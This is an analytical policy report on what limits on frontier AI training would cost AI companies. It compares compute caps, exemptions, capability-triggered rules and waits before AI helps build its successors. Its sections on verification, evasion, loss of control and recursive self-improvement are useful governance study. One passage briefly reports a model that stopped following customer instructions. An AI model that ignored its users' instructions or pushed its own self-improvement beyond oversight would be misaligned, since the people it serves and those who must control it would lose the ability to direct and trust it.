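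*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is more pessimistic still. It describes civilian and military AI as the same technology in different settings, calls software unobservable and says the barriers to entry are low. The barriers are low for small models that anyone can download, but not for a frontier training run that needs more than 100,000 chips.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts the theory for AI in general but argues that superintelligence is an exception. A project to build it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and nothing in the economy can depend on a system that doesn't exist yet. Governments could also keep these data centres separate from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors would learn little about the armed forces. *The Manhattan Trap* acknowledges that verification would get harder if developers learned to spread a training run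 over many sites or to use much less computing power.

I find this only partly convincing. Nothing yet depends on a future model, but the data centres that might produce a superintelligence also produce the next commercial model. An inspector could see that a training run was very large, but not whether it was meant to produce a superintelligence or a commercial model.

A compute cap avoids this problem because it applies to a training run whatever its purpose, much as the superpowers' 150-kiloton limit applied to both weapon tests and single peaceful explosions. But very few people wanted a peaceful explosion above 150 kilotons, whereas AI companies want to sell the products of their largest runs. Covering every purpose makes a compute cap easier to check, but it also makes the cap cost companies more.

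Inspectors would also need something to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can check, and that no comparable method can detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. This is a serious problem for a treaty about what models can do, but less serious for a compute cap, because chips and electricity are physical. Checking a cap would still be difficult, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that governments might spend billions of dollars to evade detection.

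### Which conditions does AI training meet?

**Rules that bind competitors.** American CFC producers lost business when only their own government acted, and DuPont's support for the Montreal Protocol depended partly on assurances that European producers wouldn't gain from it. The chemical treaty penalised countries that stayed out. No treaty covers AI training today, so it doesn't meet this condition. It could, because only a few companies train frontier models, much as fewer than half a dozen major producers dominated CFCs. These AI companies are mostly in the United States and China, so an agreement between those two governments would cover most of the competition.

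These industries still had something to sell after the limits. DuPont expected to have substitutes, while chemical companies and power stations kept their existing products because governments could separate them from weapons. An industry doesn't seem to need both. Under a compute cap, AI companies would have no substitute for the next frontier model, but they could keep selling the models they already have. That would protect much of their current income but little of the growth their investors have paid for.

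**Agreement about the danger.** Maxwell and Briscoe think the Montreal Protocol needed public fear and scientific evidence as well as favourable economics. The ozone hole frightened people in 1985, and within three years scientists had measured the chlorine responsible. Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe like that, and governments that disagree about the risk will also disagree about how much income is worth giving up.

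The three cases are good evidence that states can limit a profitable technology. They are much weaker evidence that states would accept a compute cap, because no industry in these cases had to give up its most important future product without a replacement.

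## Can a limit on training spare commercial use?

Governments limited chemical weapons and nuclear bombs without closing chemical plants or power stations. A limit on AI training would be much cheaper if it could also leave most commercial use alone. There are four main designs:

- a compute cap that leaves existing models in use
- exemptions from a cap for particular uses, such as medicine
- limits that apply only when a model shows a dangerous ability
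- limits on the pace of development, including on how soon AI systems may help to build their successors.

AI firms could lose both the income their models earn now and the income they expect from better models. Suppose an industry's revenue would double every year with new models, and half of that growth would come from customers finding more uses for the models they already have. If training stopped, revenue would grow by 50% a year. After two years it would be 2.25 times its starting level rather than four times, which is 44% less than the firms expected. Nobody knows the real split, but a limit could spare all of today's income and still cost firms much of the income they expected later.

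### Capping compute and leaving existing models alone

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that Aaron Scher and three colleagues published in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. The treaty text on the website If Anyone Builds It would also ban post-training runs above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

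These limits are far below what leading firms use. If sixteen H100 chips can perform 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week, 100,000 of them would reach the cap in under three hours. Even DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from 2025, used four to five times the training compute the cap allows.

The draft lets firms keep running models they trained before the cap, however large the training runs were, so at first the cap would spare almost all current sales. Anthropic and OpenAI took in about $27 billion between July and September 2026, all of it from models they had already trained. Both companies would also save some of what they now spend on training.

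Existing models would still become less useful in some ways. A model trained in 2026 won't know the programming tools of 2028 unless it looks them up or its developer adds them in post-training. The limit on post-training equals about ten weeks of computing on sixteen H100s. That might be enough to correct a fault or adapt a model to a new kind of document, but probably not to improve it so much that customers would pay more.

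The draft also affects companies that only run models. It requires any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored facility. A bank or hospital with a larger cluster would have to move the chips or submit to monitoring. At first inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips, though Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on them could later replace some inspections.

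Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also think it might have to last for decades, so losses could continue long after the two years in the example.

### How better methods weaken a cap

A cap limits the computation used in training, but more efficient algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same computation. Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run is 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, 500 times the cap. If efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, a run at the cap will match the capability of that larger run after log 500 ÷ log *r* years.

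| Yearly improvement in efficiency | What a run at the cap would be worth after two years, in today's FLOP | Years until it matches 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 5.7 |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.5 |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1.5 |

Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate. Peter Barnett, who is also one of the draft treaty's four authors, cites estimates ranging from three to sixty times a year in *The Closing Window* (2026). Progress might slow under a cap, because researchers discover and test many improvements with large experiments that the cap would forbid. But improvement isn't always steady. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven, which is nearly two years of progress at the threefold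 rate.

This is why the draft also restricts research. It would forbid work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes the agreement harder to verify, but would still allow narrow systems. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Governments would also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research.

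Without research limits, small computers would eventually become a problem too. If training efficiency tripled every year, a run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which needs no approval, would match a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today after a little over four years. Governments could keep lowering the thresholds, but they would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually ordinary consumer machines.

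The research limits make the agreement more expensive for firms. A cap alone would delay better models by a few years, and firms could still expect to sell them later. Effective research limits would remove most of that future income. They might also keep existing services expensive, because some methods that make training more efficient also make models cheaper to run.

Firms normally put the savings from better methods into building stronger models. In an early 2025 interview (Schneider, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*), Amodei estimated that the cost of a given quality of model was falling about fourfold a year. He added that developers were still spending more because stronger models were so useful. A cap would block that extra spending, but firms could still use better methods to build stronger models within the limit.

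### Exemptions for medicine, cars and other uses

The treaty text on If Anyone Builds It lets an Executive Council grant exemptions by a two-thirds vote. These can cover safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the agency's director considers safe. An exempt training run could exceed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP under the agency's supervision. The council could also treat smaller runs of a particular kind as approved by default.

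The United States and China would be the council's only initial members, so a two-thirds majority would require both. An American drug company that wanted to train a large medical model would therefore need Chinese consent, and a Chinese carmaker would need American consent. The council could later admit other states, and a two-thirds majority might then no longer require both countries.

The agency would still oversee runs below the cap if they used between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. It would receive all the training code and an estimate of the compute, and its staff would have supervised access to the data. A run could go ahead if the agency didn't respond within 30 days, but the agency could extend that deadline. It could also order a pause if the model began to show worrying behaviour. Companies would probably worry about trade secrets, as some chemical makers did.

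Exemptions for narrow AI are harder to abuse than the exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions, which created a loophole. A nuclear explosive for digging a canal was effectively a bomb, but a model trained only to drive a car can't write software or plan a cyberattack. Inspectors who can see the model's data and code have a reasonable chance of confirming that it is what the company claims.

Medicine is a harder case because the abilities that speed up drug discovery can also help attackers develop dangerous viruses, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* warns. A narrow model can therefore still be dangerous. Inspectors could correctly conclude that a company had trained a model for medicine and still allow an ability that the limit was meant to prevent.

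A licence for a general-purpose model restricts who uses the model without changing what it can do. Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected organisations in April 2026 because it considered the model too dangerous for the public. An unauthorised group gained access on the day of the announcement, according to TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary on Anthropic.

Exemptions for medicine and cars would protect little income for Anthropic and OpenAI, which mostly sell general-purpose models. The exemptions would mainly help drug companies, carmakers and the specialists who build models for them. If governments also exempted office work and programming, doing so would protect far more income, but the cap would then apply to hardly any commercial training runs.

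### Customers pay for dangerous abilities

Anthropic's proposed rules for AI developers focus on four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that automates AI research. The last three are closely tied to what businesses buy. A model that finds security flaws in a customer's software can also find them for a hacker. An agent that works for hours without help saves more labour than one that needs constant attention, but it also has more chance to do damage before anyone notices. A model that programs well can help to build a better model.

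Firms under a cap could try to keep their income growing with post-training, better algorithms or longer inference, in which a model does more computation before it answers. Each method makes a model more useful without a large new training run, but can also make it more dangerous. The draft restricts the first two but leaves inference on existing models unrestricted. Barnett warns that longer inference might raise a model's abilities to a dangerous level. If that took a lot of computing power, it would have to run on large clusters that inspectors already monitored.

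One reply is that the danger may come from a few abilities that most customers don't need. This is fairly convincing for biology, because an accountant loses nothing if a model can't help design a virus. It is much less convincing for programming, since Anthropic's business customers pay mainly for software and office work.

Firms can still sell a model while blocking some dangerous uses. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the general public. In November it released new versions of both and again limited Mythos to vetted organisations, Freedom Bunker reports. Anthropic evidently expects many customers to pay for a powerful model with restrictions. But restrictions on customers don't stop a thief from copying the model, or a developer from using it for its own research.

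Another version of the reply is that only frontier models are dangerous, and most customers could manage with something weaker. There is little public evidence on which models customers buy. Freedom Bunker reports that American companies rely heavily on Chinese open-weight models, some of them up to 30 times cheaper than American ones. It also reports that a congressional report in November urged the United States to build its own. One paying customer, who writes TechTrenches, went back from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.5 because the newer model had stopped following instructions, and avoided the newest model for most of the year.

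A cheap model can still be a strong one, however. Freedom Bunker puts one Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, only 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index. If that score is a fair guide, customers who choose Kimi get close to frontier performance for less money, so their choice is little evidence of whether they would accept a much weaker model.

A model's share of use can also differ from its share of income. Suppose a frontier model costs customers 30 times as much per task as a cheap one. If they gave 30 out of every 31 tasks to the cheap model, the frontier model would account for half of their spending. Most use could therefore continue under a limit on frontier models, even if much of the industry's income depended on them.

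Customers could still buy the best existing models under a joint cap. If most of them are content with those models, they would lose little by not getting the next generation. But Anthropic's growth slowed in the summer of 2026, when its models reportedly compared poorly with its rivals', which suggests that some valuable customers care about small differences in quality.

### Limits that depend on what a model can do

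A government could block only models that show dangerous abilities, instead of limiting compute. Firms could then train and sell everything else. Many developers already have rules of this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares a dozen companies' policies and finds that they set both thresholds for dangerous abilities and conditions for halting a release.

Amodei wants to make such rules compulsory. In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and offers five principles for legislation instead. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describe them in more detail:

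1. Developers assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models. The government can block a release, and can also block internal training or use, if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
4. Developers wait before they use a new frontier model to build a more advanced one.
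5. Developers meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

The second and fifth principles depend on what a model can do. According to TechTrenches, an agency would set capability thresholds and could block a model that crossed one without matching safeguards. The rules would apply only to developers at or near the frontier. A developer with good enough safeguards could therefore keep selling a very capable model.

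Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. But Anthropic went on selling its other models, and its revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters. The temporary block seems mainly to have shortened Anthropic's lead rather than driven away customers.

The commercial cost depends heavily on where the government sets the trigger. In October, Anthropic promoted a draft bill with a much narrower trigger than the one Amodei's essay proposes. TechTrenches reports that only the Commerce Department could have asked a federal judge to stop a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Such a rule would put almost no sales at risk. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI wrote in a social media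 post, quoted by Common Dreams, that people should judge Anthropic by its actions, including its lobbying, rather than by its chief executive's essays.

OpenAI published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's, asking for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, but it gave no numerical threshold or way to enforce one. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone much further, introducing a bill that would permanently ban AI more capable than humans. The bill would also pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules were in place, so during the pause its commercial effect would be closer to that of a compute cap.

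The main weakness of a capability limit is that a developer can measure a model's abilities reliably only after at least some of the training. By then the developer has spent much of the money and has a strong reason to argue that the model is safe. Scher and colleagues think that nobody can predict well enough when dangerous abilities will appear, so they would stop large training runs in advance.

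Tests can also miss dangers. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argue that regulators don't know how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, and that official approval could make risky work look safe. Mowshowitz worries that a company could meet a legal requirement for risk reports without being honest about the risk. A compute cap could also miss a small but dangerous model, but inspectors can at least count chips.

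### Slowing AI that builds AI

Amodei's fourth principle is a limit on the pace of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. He suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in this way. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic's wait does not apply to safety research.

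A company can still sell its new model during the wait, assuming the model passes its tests. It loses money only because the next model arrives later. METR's evaluation of Anthropic provides a basis for estimating that delay. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from the company's use of AI.

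If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would move at a pace of 1.2 without AI's help. A wait that took away all of that help would therefore slow the company's progress by 40%. A 90-day wait would then delay the next model by 36 days, a 60-day wait by 24 days and Anthropic's 14-day wait by less than six.

The real delays should be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model. METR's estimate of the speed-up is also uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times, which would put the delay from a 90-day wait between 17 and 48 days. Outsiders can't easily narrow that range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

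At the central estimate, a developer that would otherwise produce a new frontier model every six months would be about four months behind after two years. That commercial loss is modest compared with the loss from a cap that forbids those models. The wait would set developers back further as AI did more of the research. If AI made research ten times as fast, losing all its help for 90 days would delay the next model by about 81 days. This growing delay fits Amodei's purpose, which he compares to the control rod in a nuclear reactor.

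The low cost is also why critics think the proposal is too weak. According to Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. A 90-day wait could still allow four generations of models in a year, and it doesn't limit how much each one improves on the last. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably require an agreement with China.

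The law would bind only American developers. A 36-day delay to each half-yearly model adds up to roughly two months a year, so a six-month lead over China would disappear in about three years if Chinese developers kept up their current pace. But Chinese developers partly copy the leaders, so they might slow down too. If China observed the same wait, the delay wouldn't shrink the American lead, but each government would need a way to check the other's companies.

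That would be difficult because inspectors would need to know which model helped with which research, and satellites and chip counts can't show this. They would need the company's internal records and someone to decide what counts as safety work. TechTrenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic checks the 14-day wait. Embedded evaluators could, but Mowshowitz writes that AI companies have not given them full employee access, partly to protect intellectual property. A company seems unlikely to give a rival government's inspectors more access than that.

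The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggests preparing to slow down without doing so yet. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, its researchers Fist and Khan want the government to choose measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. This would spare nearly all income for now, but it would work only if the government recognised the danger in time to use the measures it had prepared.

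### When governments would have to monitor inference

Caps on training compute sacrifice relatively little commercial value because they don't restrict inference. Barnett explains that this holds only while no existing model is catastrophically dangerous. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe directly, could substantially help to develop such a model, or could be modified to do either.

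A ban on training doesn't contain a model like that once it exists. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. Deleting it wouldn't reassure other countries either, because nobody could prove that every copy was gone. The weights, the numbers that make up the model, take up about one terabyte for the largest open models, roughly the capacity of an ordinary hard drive.

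Governments would then have to monitor inference. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons or doing AI research, or check that the chips were running only approved models. The second method would probably suit businesses better, because inspectors wouldn't need to know what customers were asking. But either method would have to cover even small groups of chips, including many in ordinary offices and universities.

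If rival governments didn't trust the monitoring, they might have to switch the chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. That would end the income from running inference on them. The commercial cost of restraint could therefore rise suddenly if governments waited until after the first catastrophically dangerous model to cap training. A cap before then would leave existing sales alone.

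This may already be a problem. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft in 2025, when they considered current models safe to keep using. A year later, METR found that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up in Anthropic's progress. According to Freedom Bunker, people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI said in November that both companies had unreleased models too dangerous for the public. These reports don't establish that any model meets Barnett's definition. But a treaty signed now might at least have to forbid firms from using some existing models for AI research, a rule most customers would not notice.

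### How an end date changes the cost

A temporary limit postpones some income instead of cancelling it. At an interest rate of 10%, $100 that arrives two years late is worth about $83 today. The delay costs $17, whereas a permanent ban would cost the whole $100. The $17 estimate is too low for a firm with large debts, which might go bankrupt while it waited, or for one whose customers could move to a developer outside the agreement.

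In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines how a compute cap might end. The treaties he surveys, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, don't specify conditions under which the whole agreement lapses. Most of their exit rules cover the withdrawal of a single country. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely continue. Governments could then raise the cap in steps.

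A fixed end date would be easy to verify, but firms could prepare for it. They could collect chips and data and save up new methods for the first legal run. If efficiency improved threefold a year during a two-year cap, that run would be as effective as one using nine times as much compute today. Firms would quickly recover some of their lost progress, and the danger would return just as quickly unless safety researchers had used the two years well. Finke notes that governments might have to extend the restrictions to cover such preparations.

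Ending the limit only when AI is safe would address the danger more directly, but governments would have to agree on what "safe" means. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions that include years of success in making AI systems pursue their makers' goals and an expert consensus that the methods work. Investors couldn't predict when such conditions would be met, so they might treat the limit as permanent. Finke also expects companies with money at stake to work hard to satisfy the wording of any condition, regardless of its purpose.

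A country might want to leave early because a state outside the agreement was catching up. Finke recommends four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre has taken to build. If the departing country kept the rules until its notice expired and then needed four to six months for a training run, its rivals would have eight to ten months before it had a new frontier model. A longer notice period would protect them better but make governments with a valuable AI industry more reluctant to sign.

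### The four designs compared

The table assumes that all the leading developers follow the same rules and that governments don't yet need to monitor inference.

| Design | Income spared at first | Income spared after two years | Danger it lets through | What inspectors must check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap, existing models free | Nearly all current sales | Sales of existing models, including new uses for them, but none from new frontier models | Misuse of existing models, longer inference, and better methods if the research limits fail | Where chips are, whether they are training or running models, and what researchers are working on |
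| Cap with exemptions | The same, plus some specialised products | More for drug companies and carmakers, but little more for general-purpose developers | The same, plus dangerous biology and general-purpose models trained under a narrow label | The same, plus the data, code and abilities of each exempt model |
| Limits triggered by dangerous abilities | Everything except models that fail the tests | Most income, if safeguards keep up with abilities | Abilities that tests miss or find too late | Test results, safeguards and how developers use models internally |
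| 60-to-90-day wait before a model helps to build its successor | Nearly everything | Most income, with new models up to about four months late at METR's central estimate | Nearly all the same abilities, somewhat later | Which models each developer uses for which research |
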